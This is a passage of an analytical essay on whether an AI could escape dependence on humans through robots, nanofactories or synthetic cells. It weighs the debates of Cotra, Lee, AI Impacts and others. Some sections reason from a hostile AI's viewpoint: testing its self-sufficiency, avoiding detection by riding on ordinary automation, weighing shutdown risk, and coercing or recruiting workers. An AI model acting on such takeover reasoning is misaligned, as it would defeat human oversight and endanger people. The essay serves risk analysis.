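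An AI in a data centre starts with far more knowledge than De Luc had, but it cannot lift a flask or make its own replacement parts. It may also have little time, because the specialised chips that run AI systems last about five to seven years, according to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. The history of science is good evidence that knowledge and instruments can improve each other from a crude start, but it gives little reason to think that a system with no hands could begin the process, or that one with clumsy hands could finish it before its chips failed.

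### A threshold instead of a circle

If knowledge and bodies come in degrees, each may still depend so heavily on the other that a weak system gets nowhere. A toy model illustrates this. Let a single number *x* stand for how good both the system's knowledge and its bodies are. Progress needs both, so the model multiplies them, and capability in the next round is

*x*² / 10.

The number 10 is arbitrary and the model does not describe any real technology. Three starting points give these results:

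| Start | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| 9.9 | 9.8 | 9.6 | 9.2 |
| 12 | 14.4 | 20.7 | 43.0 |

A system that starts below 10 declines, because its machines wear out before it has learned enough to replace them. One that starts above 10 grows faster and faster. The original circle still holds as a special case, since a system that starts at zero stays there. But a system that starts with some capability may be able to escape. Mutual dependence then creates a threshold, and the dispute is about where the system starts relative to it.

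Intelligence would matter in this model by lowering the threshold. If a cleverer system got more out of the same equipment, so that the divisor was 7 instead of 10, a system starting at 8 would rise to 9.1, 11.9 and then 20.4. A system starting at zero would stay at zero whatever the divisor. An observer could also find it hard to tell a doomed system from a promising one, since the system starting at 9.9 loses only about 7 per cent of its capability in three rounds.

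Outside help can also remove the obstacle. If people add 3 points of capability in every round, a system that starts at zero rises slowly, to 3, then 3.9, then 4.5, and passes 10 in the tenth round. From then on it could grow without help. If people added only 2 points a round, it would get stuck at about 2.8. Permanent and temporary dependence on help can therefore look alike for a long time.

Some loops have no threshold of this kind. In the simple model of the three plates, the error shrinks from any starting size, because each comparison removes part of it and the plates don't wear much in the meantime. The NYU slides compare epistemic iteration with Newton's method for solving equations, which improves a guess by repeating a calculation but can fail if the first guess is too far from the answer. For the equation arctan *x* = 0, whose answer is 0, a first guess of 1 leads to −0.57, 0.12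 and −0.001, but a first guess of 1.5 leads to −1.7, 2.3 and −5.1, moving further from 0 each time.

A robot industry would resemble the toy model more than the plates, because its machines wear out. The break-even lifetime for a robot population, two years in the earlier example, is a real threshold, although better designs could change it. Fix in effect puts machines close to zero, while Cotra thinks they will more likely than not pass the threshold within ten years. Arguing about circularity cannot settle which of them is right. A better guide would be the hours of human work needed to build and maintain each new generation of robots and chips, including work at suppliers. If that total leveled off well above zero, it would support Fix.

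### Testing one's own self-sufficiency

A system above the threshold might not know that it is. AI Impacts bases a practical version of the circle on this uncertainty, replying to Yudkowsky's warning that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. If that happened today, the AI would lose the people who run its power stations and make its chips. It might believe it could do their work, but it would have to test the whole supply chain to be confident. Without that test, its survival would depend on skills it had never used. Robots with hands as good as a person's would reduce this risk but not remove it, because most people have capable hands and still have to learn a trade.

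A complete test would require the system to mine, refine, generate power, make chips and repair everything without human work, for long enough to replace whatever wears out. To pass, it would already have to own or control nearly all the machinery of an independent economy, which is most of the independence the test is meant to establish.

This is a weaker circle than the one about *K* and *B*, because a system can attempt a test it is not ready to pass. A power company could let robots run a station while the staff stood by to take over if something went wrong. The robots' makers would learn from the failure what to fix. But the later tests would be nearly as expensive as building the independent economy, and some would take years. If the chips last five to seven years, a one-year trial cannot show that the system can replace them all on time.

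AI Impacts also expects people to notice if an AI makes its own semiconductors or maintains its own power grid. This would be much easier to see than hidden intentions, which may be very hard to detect. People might even test for these abilities, for example by asking an AI to design a space probe that could copy itself, although the essay calls this an obviously dangerous request.

Detection depends on whether the work looks unusual. If companies were already automating mines and chip factories to save money, they would carry out many of the tests and publish the results, so an AI would not need to do anything suspicious. People would also have evidence of how close machines were to operating without human help, if anyone put it together.

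An AI could instead test parts of the system by running one factory without staff for a month, practising rebuilding a pump, or checking that it could make each spare part on a list. These tests would catch many errors, but the AI could be confident in every part without being confident in the whole. Suppose the supply chain has 100 essential stages, and tests make the AI 99 per cent sure of each. If the risks are independent, it should be only about 37 per cent sure that all of them work. To be 90 per cent sure of the whole chain, it would need to be about 99.9 per cent sure of each stage.

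Stages that each pass a test alone can still fail when they all have to run at once. Suppose an AI has 100 repair robots and ten factories, each of which needs 60 robots to run without people. It could test the factories one at a time, and every test would succeed. If the human staff of all ten left at once, it would need 600 robots. A test can also miss a factory's dependence on people elsewhere, for example if its bearings still come from a supplier with human machinists. Similarly, two metal plates can fit each other without being flat, and the error shows only when they are checked against a third.

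Rare and slow failures are harder still to find. If a fault stops production once in ten years on average, a one-year test has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Running a hundred identical factories for a year would probably reveal the fault, unless it comes from ageing, because all hundred would be too new to show it.

How much this uncertainty would restrain an AI depends on its alternatives. AI Impacts considers it unacceptable for a system with long-term goals to gamble on its survival. It accepts that the argument does not apply to a system without such goals, though that system would also have less reason to seize power. But waiting may be a gamble too. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of surviving without people. It should wait if it puts its chance of surviving among them at 80 per cent, but the untested supply chain looks better if it expects people to replace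 it soon and puts that chance at 40 per cent. The argument is therefore strongest for an AI that people are not about to switch off.

A reader objected that the essay overstates the obstacles because it never seriously tries to solve them from the AI's point of view. Some partial solutions are obvious. The AI could stockpile chips and spare parts, which would give it years to correct mistakes, and it could keep the workers it still needed. The essay considers whether the AI could enslave or persuade them, but argues that winning over everyone with the relevant skills, in many countries, would be much harder than winning over a small chosen group. That is fair for the whole supply chain, but an AI that had automated most of it would need fewer people. None of these measures supports the essay's main target, the scenario in which everyone dies in the same second.

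### Starting from what people already know

The claim that a system starts with neither *K* nor *B* is false of any AI that people are likely to build. It would start with a large part of the scientific literature and run on chips in a powered building, in a world with about five million factory robots. It could therefore skip many of the early rounds. Holtzapffel advised machinists who had finished three flat plates to reserve one for making and correcting others, because it is "considerably less troublesome to copy a good standard" than to originate one.

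Someone who accepts the circularity objection can reply that this concedes the point, because people made the first plates, thermometers and robots, so the AI did need help. That is true of the machines' origins, and nothing machines do later could make it false, but it doesn't limit what they could do later. By the same standard, no living engineer has built a bridge without help, since they all learned from other people and used tools other people had made.

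The objection has more force against a system that no longer has people's help, only what they left behind, because that inheritance is incomplete and parts of it decay. An AI can store perfect copies of a textbook in many places, but it cannot copy a technician's unrecorded trick after the technician has died. A lithography machine will stop when a part fails that no other machine can make. The two Whitworth plates in the Science Museum Group's collection are more than 130 years old, while the chips may last only five to seven years. The system would have to develop each missing skill or make each missing part before the equipment it needed for that work wore out.

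## Bodies made of molecules or cells

An AI might avoid the wait for mines, chip factories and robot hands by finding a body that needs none of them. Living cells already maintain and copy themselves using common materials. Some people who expect an AI takeover therefore think a superintelligence could skip industry by designing very small machines that reproduce as cells do. Such machines would have nearly complete closure from the start, which would largely answer premise 2 of the embodiment argument. Premise 3 would be harder to answer, because nobody has built such machines and much of the necessary knowledge is missing.

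### The appeal of small machines

A photosynthetic bacterium builds itself from air, water, light and dissolved minerals. Like von Neumann's machine among its spare parts, it finds its materials ready to use, since carbon dioxide molecules are interchangeable and don't need to be cut to size. The fastest of these bacteria double in about two hours in ideal conditions. At that rate, a cell weighing a trillionth of a gram would become a ton of cells after about 60 doublings, or five days, whereas NASA's lunar factory would have needed a year to unpack.

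Real populations run out of some resource long before that. *grey goo is unlikely*, an online essay, points out that a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria. Even a cell's closure therefore depends on its environment.

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* lists other reasons why the idea appeals to people who write about takeover. The machines could operate without people, multiply within weeks and escape notice. They might also provide more computing power than chips. To make the AI self-sufficient, the tiny machines would have to do its computing or build and repair equipment that could, because otherwise it would still depend on a data centre. The essay rules out moving an AI's computations into ordinary biological material.

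### Drexler, Smalley and the molecular assembler

In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman imagined factories that built smaller factories, and eventually machines that built things with atomic precision. K. Eric Drexler developed the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He proposed molecular assemblers, devices that would guide chemical reactions by positioning reactive molecules precisely. In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a liquid or gas react when they happen to collide. An assembler would instead press a chosen molecule against a chosen spot, a process called mechanosynthesis.

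Drexler expected assemblers to be very productive because smaller parts can move back and forth more often. An arm a million times shorter, moving at the same speed, can make a million times as many strokes a second. An assembler made of a billion atoms that placed one atom per stroke, at a million strokes a second, could copy itself in about 17 minutes. But if one stroke in a million went wrong, the copy would contain about a thousand mistakes. Drexler argued that well-chosen reactions could be as reliable as the switches in a computer. Cells cope with much higher error rates by checking, repairing and replacing their parts.

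The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that molecular assemblers were impossible because their "fingers" would be too fat to control every atom in a reaction and too sticky to let go. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents the two men's later letters on the subject. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes do precise chemistry without them, and so do ribosomes, the structures in cells that make proteins.

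Smalley wrote that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, and that living things cannot make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. He argued that an assembler that used enzymes would have the same limits, while one that did not would need a kind of chemistry "that has eluded us for centuries".

Drexler chose to do without enzymes. In his "nanofactory", conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction. He expected the list of reactions that worked reliably to be "very, very short".

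Smalley's claim about water was too strong, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents. In a 2004 letter reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler said he had found no scientist who would endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water. But neither point showed that anyone could build an assembler, and only experiments could show how long Smalley's list was.

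The nanofactory was also quite unlike a free-living cell. Drexler described a desktop machine, with no swarms of roaming replicators. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that tried to develop the idea, says it would need electricity, cooling and a feed of simple hydrocarbons such as propane. Such a factory might copy itself, but it would depend on a gas supply and a power grid.

### Designing without trial and error

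Yudkowsky's takeover scenarios feature "diamondoid bacteria", which would be as strong as Drexler's materials and, like cells, would reproduce on their own, using sunlight and elements from the air. In his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin", he offered them as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. In the first steps, much as in the Singularity story of the 2000s, made-to-order proteins form a crude factory that builds stronger machinery.

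*Contra EY*, a reply to Yudkowsky from the same year, objects that this plan assumes the AI would get every stage right without trial and error. It cites the development times of inventions that had little earlier work to build on. The Wright brothers needed four years to build a working aeroplane, and the first mass-produced one came 23 years later. Messenger-RNA vaccines took 36 years to go from first synthesis to mass production, and LEDs took at least 30 years to become useful for commercial lighting. Because an AI would have to do its experiments through human hands, the essay expects it to take at least 30 years too, however clever it was, but accepts that it would probably succeed in the end.

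Readers replied that these intervals include years when few people were working on the problem or when suitable materials did not exist. One pointed out that 200,000 aircraft had served in the First World War within 15 years of the first flight. The 30-year figure partly measures how long inventions took to become cheap and common, so it is weak evidence of the minimum number of experiments they required.

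The readers also argued about whether simulation could replace the experiments. One wrote that exact simulation of many physical systems would take an impossible amount of computing. Another answered that an AI could choose designs that were easy to predict. For example, if the energy needed to break a chemical bond varied by 5 per cent with its surroundings, a machine could apply 10 per cent extra and ignore the variation. The AI could also avoid proteins whose folding was hard to calculate.

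This is a good reply to the demand for exact simulation, and engineers use safety margins for the same reason. But a margin protects only against the kinds of error the designer has foreseen. Ten per cent more energy would not help if the tool reacted with a stray molecule that nobody had considered. Another reader observed that almost every software failure looks avoidable in hindsight, yet people cannot write large programs without testing them. A superintelligence would surely need fewer tests than people do, but it is a much bolder assumption that it would need none for a machine with hundreds of new parts that all affect one another.

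Simulations have improved since then. In 2026 ScienceBlog reported that Zan Luthey-Schulten's group at the University of Illinois had simulated the whole life cycle of a bacterium with only 493 genes, from copying its DNA to dividing. The model follows molecules instead of every atom, but it requires their reaction rates, which biologists could measure in real cells. The designer of an entirely new machine would have to predict its reaction rates or build part of the machine to measure them.

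### The trouble with diamond

In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), titotal examined what happened when researchers tried to develop Drexler's idea. The Nanofactory Collaboration began in the early 2000s. Its main members were Robert Freitas, who had co-written the NASA report on lunar factories, and Ralph Merkle. They chose diamond and related carbon structures for their strength and stiffness, and hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

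Their first task was to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface with a tool, then pull the tool away without them. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the wall and then ripping your hand away. The group's calculations indicated that pulling the tool back would take less energy if the carbon came with it. In simulations, a tool containing germanium failed four times out of five and one containing silicon failed every time. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe. The calculations also showed that two loaded tools would tend to fuse if they met.

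Only one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, joined the project. After ten months the team had a few blurry images of a diamond surface, so it switched to silicon, which is much easier to prepare. titotal guessed that nanofactories would take at least 60 more years at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all.

Kokotajlo replied that the question was whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years, not how fast research was currently moving. He was 95 per cent confident that some kind of general-purpose nanofactory was physically possible, and "wildly" guessed a 50 per cent chance that somebody would build something like one. He put the chance that it would be made of diamond-like material at only about 5 per cent.

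titotal was also more than 95 per cent confident that something self-reproducing and more impressive than bacteria was possible, though perhaps not much more impressive. The two disagreed mainly about time. titotal expected experiments to be the bottleneck, because laboratory staff work at a human pace and an automated laboratory would itself take people years to build. Kokotajlo thought that staff who simply followed the AI's instructions could go faster, and that a specialised laboratory might take less than a year or perhaps a couple of years. Neither had a way to estimate how many experiments the work would take.

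Yudkowsky said in the same discussion that he now mostly spoke of "covalently bonded" bacteria, because when he said "diamondoid", people objected that nobody knew how to build diamond lattices. Covalent bonds are strong links in which atoms share electrons. They also hold a protein's chain together, although weaker forces keep the chain folded.

Using softer materials instead of diamond avoids the problems that Moriarty met, but it may also sacrifice the stiffness that, as another reader noted, was supposed to let the parts work with atomic precision every time. Machines made of softer materials would probably work more like cells, with parts that drift, steps that sometimes fail, and a system for repair and recycling. They might be just as hard to design.

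Readers of the LessWrong copy of titotal's post *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* disagreed about whether the failure of one proposal should make anyone less worried. One compared Yudkowsky to a passenger who keeps warning that a ship's boilers will explode and, when an engineer refutes this, says that the ship will hit a sandbar instead. Another replied that the real warning was about a brilliant saboteur, and the boilers were only an example. A superintelligence might find a method that nobody has thought of, but people whose best example fails should become at least slightly less confident.

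### What researchers had built by late 2026

Work on mechanosynthesis has revived since titotal described it as "fairly dead". The 2025 paper *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* describes a method based on a microscope that detects single atoms with a very sharp probe. Researchers usually treat the probe as the tool and the surface beneath it as the workpiece. In the inverted method, tool molecules stand on the surface and the structure grows on the end of the probe. To change tools, the operator moves the probe to another molecule.

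The Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies used this method to place pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon, as reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026). The tool was a small carbon cage containing germanium, much like the one simulated earlier. A month later, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) described tools that add carbon atoms and others that remove silicon atoms. Some reactions therefore belong on Smalley's list of reliable ones, and they need neither enzymes nor water.

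These experiments are still very far from an assembler. The carbon pairs were placed at 4 degrees above absolute zero, on silicon instead of diamond. Chemists had to make the tool molecules beforehand, and the microscope cannot make another microscope.

Biologists have come closer to building something that reproduces itself. In July 2026 Kate Adamala, Aaron Engelhart and their colleagues at the University of Minnesota announced SpudCell, a membrane packed with non-living ingredients that grows, copies its DNA and divides. In Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* (2026), the origin-of-life researcher Jack Szostak says he knows of no other artificial cell made from biological components that has progressed so far. Other groups had made membranes divide and DNA copy itself, but Science News' *No, SpudCells aren’t alive* reports that nobody had linked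 the two so that the DNA controlled growth and division.

SpudCell cannot make its own ribosomes, so the researchers take them from the bacterium *E. coli* and deliver them in tiny droplets, along with food. *Did scientists just create synthetic life?* (Youmshajekian, 2026) reports that the cells falter after about five divisions, and nobody is sure why. The ribosomes may become too thinly spread. If nothing replaced them, five divisions would leave each cell with about 3 per cent of the original number.

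The cells also lose genes, because their DNA is in several separate pieces. After five rounds of division, only about 30 per cent have the full set. That alone would not stop the population from growing, because if every cell kept dividing, one would become 32, and nearly ten of these would still have every gene. The missing ribosomes are a more basic problem. Like a space factory's "vitamin parts", they have to be imported. A ribosome consists of dozens of proteins and strands of RNA that must assemble in the right order, and Engelhart calls making one from scratch "a whole field in and of itself".

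Researchers can avoid this problem by starting with a cell that already has ribosomes. *Selection-free whole genome transplantation revives dead microbes* describes putting a synthetic genome into a bacterium whose own genome had been disabled. The bacterium came back to life, but it relied on machinery that an earlier living cell had made. An AI that modified existing organisms would likewise inherit nearly complete closure, along with the limits Smalley described. A modified microbe could not build chips or replace a cooling pump by itself.

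Designing everything from scratch would take much more knowledge. *Accounts on Synthetic Cells* (2026) states that scientists have not yet fully identified the ingredients essential to life. The proteins that OpenAI's models designed in 2026 bind to a target, which is useful in a single part, but even the very simple bacterium in the Illinois simulation has hundreds of genes whose products have to work together.

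### Cotra and Lee on the biological route

In their debate, Cotra and Lee treated molecular or cellular bodies as a separate route to self-sufficient AI. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems directing people and robots in laboratory research that eventually produces small, self-replicating, partly biological machines, perhaps the size of microbes or smaller. She finds it hard to give this route a very low probability and thinks it could overtake humanoid robots.

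Lee did not rule it out either. He said that enough smart AI would probably "figure something out", but it might require a different paradigm and take decades to develop. They mainly disagree about how quickly systems far more intelligent than the best humans could discover radically new technology.

The 2026 results make Cotra's route harder to dismiss, since human researchers achieved them without a superintelligence. They also give some support to Lee's longer timescale, because the remaining problems all seem to need a lot of laboratory work. A synthetic cell that made its own ribosomes and kept dividing for hundreds of generations would be strong evidence that the route was getting shorter. Someone would still have to develop such a cell into a system that could maintain an AI.

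## What counts as human help, and whether people will give it

In Cotra's version of the biological route, people do part of the laboratory work under AI direction. People also do some of the physical work in most other accounts of how an AI might get bodies, from the courier in the Singularity story to the Ginkgo staff who loaded GPT-5's plates. According to the embodiment argument, a system without human help cannot begin, so the argument's practical importance depends on how much help a real system would have.

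### Five degrees of help

On the following scale, each step allows everything in the steps before it and adds a new source of help:

1. No help of any kind: the system has no human workers and nothing that people have made.
2. Inherited help only: it has the knowledge, machines and infrastructure that people left behind, but nobody works for it.
3. Paid or unwitting work: people work for it because somebody pays them, or without knowing that they are serving it.
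4. Willing allies: some people help it deliberately, because they share its aims or expect to benefit.
5. Coerced work: it can force people to work.

The argument is almost certainly right for an AI with no human help of any kind, but no AI could be in that position, because people built the computers that AI runs on. The nearest realistic case is an AI that keeps its knowledge but loses its equipment. A commenter on Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, pointed out that Europeans who arrived in North America without modern tools or weapons would have needed decades to make guns from scratch.

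If the AI has only what humans have already left it, as in Cotra's thought experiment, the bottleneck argument becomes a claim that the equipment would wear out before the AI learned to replace it. That claim is almost certainly true for the AI systems and robots of 2026.

If people work for the system, they can carry out the experiments that require bodies, so the conclusion that the system cannot begin is false. The system would still depend on workers who could quit, go on strike or report it. This dependence would matter less if it had willing allies, who might do work that ordinary employees would refuse, but it would need enough of them with the right skills in the right places.

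An AI could coerce people who would otherwise refuse to help, but this would probably gain it less labour than one might expect. Forcing large numbers of people to work takes guards and informers, so the AI would first need many allies or robots. Forced workers can also work slowly or badly, which would matter especially in a chip factory, where a 1 per cent failure rate at each step ruins nearly every chip. Coercion could therefore help an AI keep power, but it is a poor explanation of how the AI would get its first bodies.

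Any AI that people are likely to build will start with paid and unwitting help. The people who run power stations, mines and chip factories already keep AI systems going, and most of them probably don't think of themselves as working for an AI. A system could keep benefiting from their labour without recruiting them, as long as it didn't give them or their employers a reason to stop.

### AI that directs human workers

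Forethought expects AI to direct manual workers before robots replace them. The workers would wear sensors, such as phones with cameras and microphones, and an AI would watch them work and advise each one in real time. It would use the same recordings to improve whole factories and industries. On complicated projects, it could track everyone's progress and adjust the plan as they worked. This requires better software but not better robots, so it could come early, although regulation and people's willingness to adapt would affect how fast it spread.

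Forethought guesses that total physical output might rise about tenfold. Its rough estimates are that the best manual workers are perhaps two to six times as productive as the average, that the best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, and that output might double again if office workers displaced by AI moved into manual work. Multiplying the lowest of these figures gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, slightly more than the tenfold guess.

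But the gains overlap, since the best firms are productive partly because they employ good workers. They also own better machines, which advice through an earpiece cannot supply. A builder with perfect instructions still has to wait for concrete to set, and ten times as many buildings would take roughly ten times as much concrete. A tenfold gain therefore seems too high for the first few years. A twofold gain would still be enormous by historical standards, and companies could use it to build robot factories.

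Forethought expects this stage to end because people can only work so efficiently. Further demand for labour would then lead to investment in better robots, and people would keep only the tasks at which they had the greatest advantage relative to machines, until robots did those better too. The recordings could also help train the robots because they would show skilled people at work in great detail, but they would leave out touch, as do the videos Brooks criticises.

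### Agents that have hired people

The first well-documented AI agents to commission physical work ran small shops. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that gives AI agents businesses to run, let a version of Claude manage a shop in Anthropic's office, and Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) said that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in. The agents used their tools well but planned badly and often put pleasing customers ahead of making money. Anthropic later found that newer models, revised instructions and extra tools made its office shop more successful.

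In a later, larger experiment, Andon Labs leased a shop in San Francisco for three years and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). The human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves (Axios, 2026, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*). SFist (2026) reported that Luna had the shop ready for opening day but forgot to schedule any staff.

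Luna also had trouble managing the people it had hired. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, so it only gave warnings and arranged extra training. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, said that a human manager would probably have acted much sooner. The shop was still losing money in September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

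A second agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm where people make the coffee. Fortune (2026) reported that Mona advertised for a barista, screened applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers without human direction. The café had taken more than $5,700 in sales when AP (2026) reported on it in May. By June, Mona had spent or lost 93.8 per cent of its original 300,000 kronor (about $28,000), according to Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), though some of that presumably went on setting up the café.

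Mona's staff supplied judgement as well as physical labour. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account, in which Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches and 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas said they could not cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode.

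Finding people was one of the easier parts of these experiments. The agents' main weaknesses were memory and practical sense, and later models will probably do better on both. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, let alone a superintelligence. But the agents also relied on a human company, which signed the lease, provided the money and legally employed the staff. No legal system recognises an AI agent as a person, as JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out, so an agent acting alone could not have taken the company's place.

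JURIST describes RentAHuman, a website that opened in 2026 and lets AI agents post tasks, choose workers and pay them. In an early case reported by Semafor, an agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. Other advertisements on the site offered $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington and $100 to play exhibition badminton.

Most of the demand seems to come from people. For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected every listing that searches of the site returned on 31 May, plus one from a rival site. Removing promotions and other irrelevant posts left 779. The sites labelled 676 of these as posted by humans and 72 as posted by agents or bots, under 20 different names. Nearly half of the 779 asked for physical action, and 404 had already been cancelled. The labels are unreliable because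 users can supply them, and the searches missed some listings. The study also looked only at what the listings requested, so it cannot show how much work anyone did.

Workers have not found it easy to get hired either. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered himself at $5 an hour and no agent contacted him. He then applied for jobs himself. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic for a start-up, and sent him ten messages in a day when he hesitated. He earned nothing in two days. RentAHuman's profile on the investor Y Combinator's website describes a more substantial use, in which people collect data for AI and robotics companies. If that data trains robots to do physical work, collecting it helps reduce the need for human workers.

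### Secret armies and ordinary jobs

People might deliver beer for an AI and still refuse to help it seize power. In a comment on Understanding AI, Lee asked how an AI with a trillion dollars and the mental labour of a million workers could build enough military equipment to overpower civilisation. Nearly every developed country requires a permit for a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Workers would realise what they were making, and some would tell the government. Building on a deserted island would first require ports and airports, which might take years, and somebody would notice the deliveries. Small workshops around the world might produce a lot of light weapons, but Lee thought a global war would also require heavy equipment.

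One reader replied that an AI would not need loyal conspirators, because millions of people already take directions from software. Warehouse workers pack whatever the system lists, and drivers follow the route on their phones. Another reader thought the spread of political conspiracy theories shows that many people can come to believe false things and act on them. Someone else answered that such movements depend on sincere believers and their companionship, which might be hard to create from nothing with software.

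Lee's argument is strong against an AI that tries to raise an army in secret, but much weaker against one that wants what people already want to build. Companies get permits for robot factories, recruit thousands of workers and publicize the results. An AI that hoped to depend less on people could do its job well and let them keep building. Its intentions might then matter very little until late in the process, since the factories would look the same whether or not it was hostile.

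### How many people an AI needs

Cotra measures this dependence by the number of people needed to keep the AI population going. She guesses that the number is now tens of millions, and she wants to track it as it falls. In her debate with Lee, she said the risk of takeover depends greatly on whether the number is a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. Once it is in the thousands or hundreds, an AI might manage with a small group of coerced people or willing defectors.

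A simple formula shows how far automation would have to go. If *W* is the number of people the supply chain would need without further automation, and machines take over a share *a* of their work, the number still needed is

*W*(1 − *a*).

If *W* is 30 million and machines take over 99 per cent of the work, the AI still needs 300,000 people. To reduce that to 3,000, machines would have to take over 99.99 per cent. The AI would have to win over about one person in 270 worldwide to get 30 million willing helpers, but fewer than one in two million to get 3,000. Those 3,000 would also have to be able to do the particular jobs that machines couldn't.

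The workers' bargaining power would depend partly on how much skill those jobs required. If the AI had all the technical knowledge and needed only somebody to follow instructions, it could replace a worker who refused. But if only a thousand engineers knew how to repair lithography machines, they could stop the whole system by walking out.

Lee doubts that thousands of people would ever be enough. He thinks a society in which an AI directed people through earpieces would need tens of millions of people. Cotra clarifies that she imagines millions of robots doing most of the work and people filling the gaps. Lee still disagrees, because the gaps are in so many places. People climb telephone poles to replace cables, crawl through narrow spaces to connect them, and work in mines and forests. If a necessary mine is in Chile and its robots can do 99 per cent of the work, somebody has to be in Chile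 to do the rest. He does not know whether the number of people needed would be in the millions or the hundreds of millions.

Keeping one person on duty at each of those places around the clock would also take more than four people working 40 hours a week, since a week has 168 hours. Ten thousand mines, factories and substations staffed this way would need more than 40,000 people, plus whoever fed and housed them. An AI could reduce this number by sending crews from site to site, holding large stocks or tolerating delays. It could also keep the AI population smaller, and so need fewer mines.

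The number of people needed might not fall as automation advances. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job, hire a person for the remainder and then expand the whole system. If machines did 99 per cent of the work and production grew a hundredfold, the AI population would need as many people as before. But it could shrink to a size that fewer people could support, so it would need fewer people to survive than to maintain its present output.

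The number of people an AI would need also depends on how long it needs them. A few thousand operators and repair crews might keep some data centres and their local power supply running for a month, but replacing the chips year after year would involve the whole supply chain. An AI that needed help only until it finished building its robots would therefore need fewer people than one that relied on human help indefinitely.

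### Whether dependence protects people

Some writers think that an AI's need for workers would make it cooperative. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, argue that species have driven others extinct by competing with them for resources, hunting them, or changing their environment, and that none of these applies to AI as it stands. People provide AI's energy, materials and chips, so a superintelligence would presumably want to preserve humanity, which is "as fundamental to AI's existence as oxygen-producing plants are to ours". They conclude that mutualism, in which two species benefit each other, is much more likely than competition.

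AI Impacts argues more narrowly that if an AI launched a sudden attack and killed everyone before it could run its own supply chain, it would in effect kill itself too, which would not serve any long-term goals it had.

Both arguments give a capable, far-sighted AI a reason not to kill the people it needs, but much less reason to treat them well. As a reader of the online post *The AI apocalypse myth* observed, humans depend on livestock, and their dependence has not led them to treat the animals well. An AI that relied on 3,000 technicians would also have a reason to protect those technicians and the people who supported them, but not the rest of the world's eight billion people.

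Dependence would also protect people only while it lasted. *The AI apocalypse myth* argues that AI systems have a symbiotic relationship with humans, so exterminating humans would be mass suicide. Readers replied that AI's reliance on people now doesn't show that it will always need them. Uber needed human drivers to make money, but it still worked on driverless cars. It later sold that business, but now offers Waymo's cars through its app in several cities. Another reader mentioned horses. Americans kept about 26 million horses and mules around 1920. Replacing most of them with tractors, cars and lorries required no hostility towards horses, and by 1960 about 3 million were left.

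The analogy with mutualism in nature fails at the same point. Species usually evolve to help each other over many generations, and often neither partner could work out how to do without the other. An AI that cooperated only because it calculated that it needed workers would have no reason to continue once it calculated that it didn't, unless it also cared about people. Replying to readers, the post's writer accepted that AI systems will eventually stop needing humans and hoped that they would have become compassionate by then. They may have, but that argument depends on their values rather than their lack of bodies.

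Richards and colleagues similarly concede that a superintelligent AI might decide humans were superfluous if mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories, data centre construction and all the logistics between them were fully automated. They consider this unlikely for the foreseeable future, because robotics advances more slowly than software. They also think each major step towards a fully automated economy would be a natural checkpoint at which people could intervene.

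The need for human help protects people only if someone is willing to withhold it, and companies are paying to remove that need. Cotra expects AI companies, chipmakers and their equipment suppliers to race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay them by more than a couple of years, because the industry sells little directly to consumers and likes new technology. If a supplier was slow to automate, an AI company could take over that part of the business. Her estimate seems too short for mines and power grids, which have many owners and strict safety rules, although the incentive to automate is real.

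The last point at which AI still depends on human help may also be hard to identify. Cotra expects a period in which AI systems do most of the research and robots do much of the physical work, while people still perform scattered tasks throughout the supply chain. Nobody would know how replaceable those people were. Companies could find out by operating without them for a while, but few would stop a profitable factory to test this.

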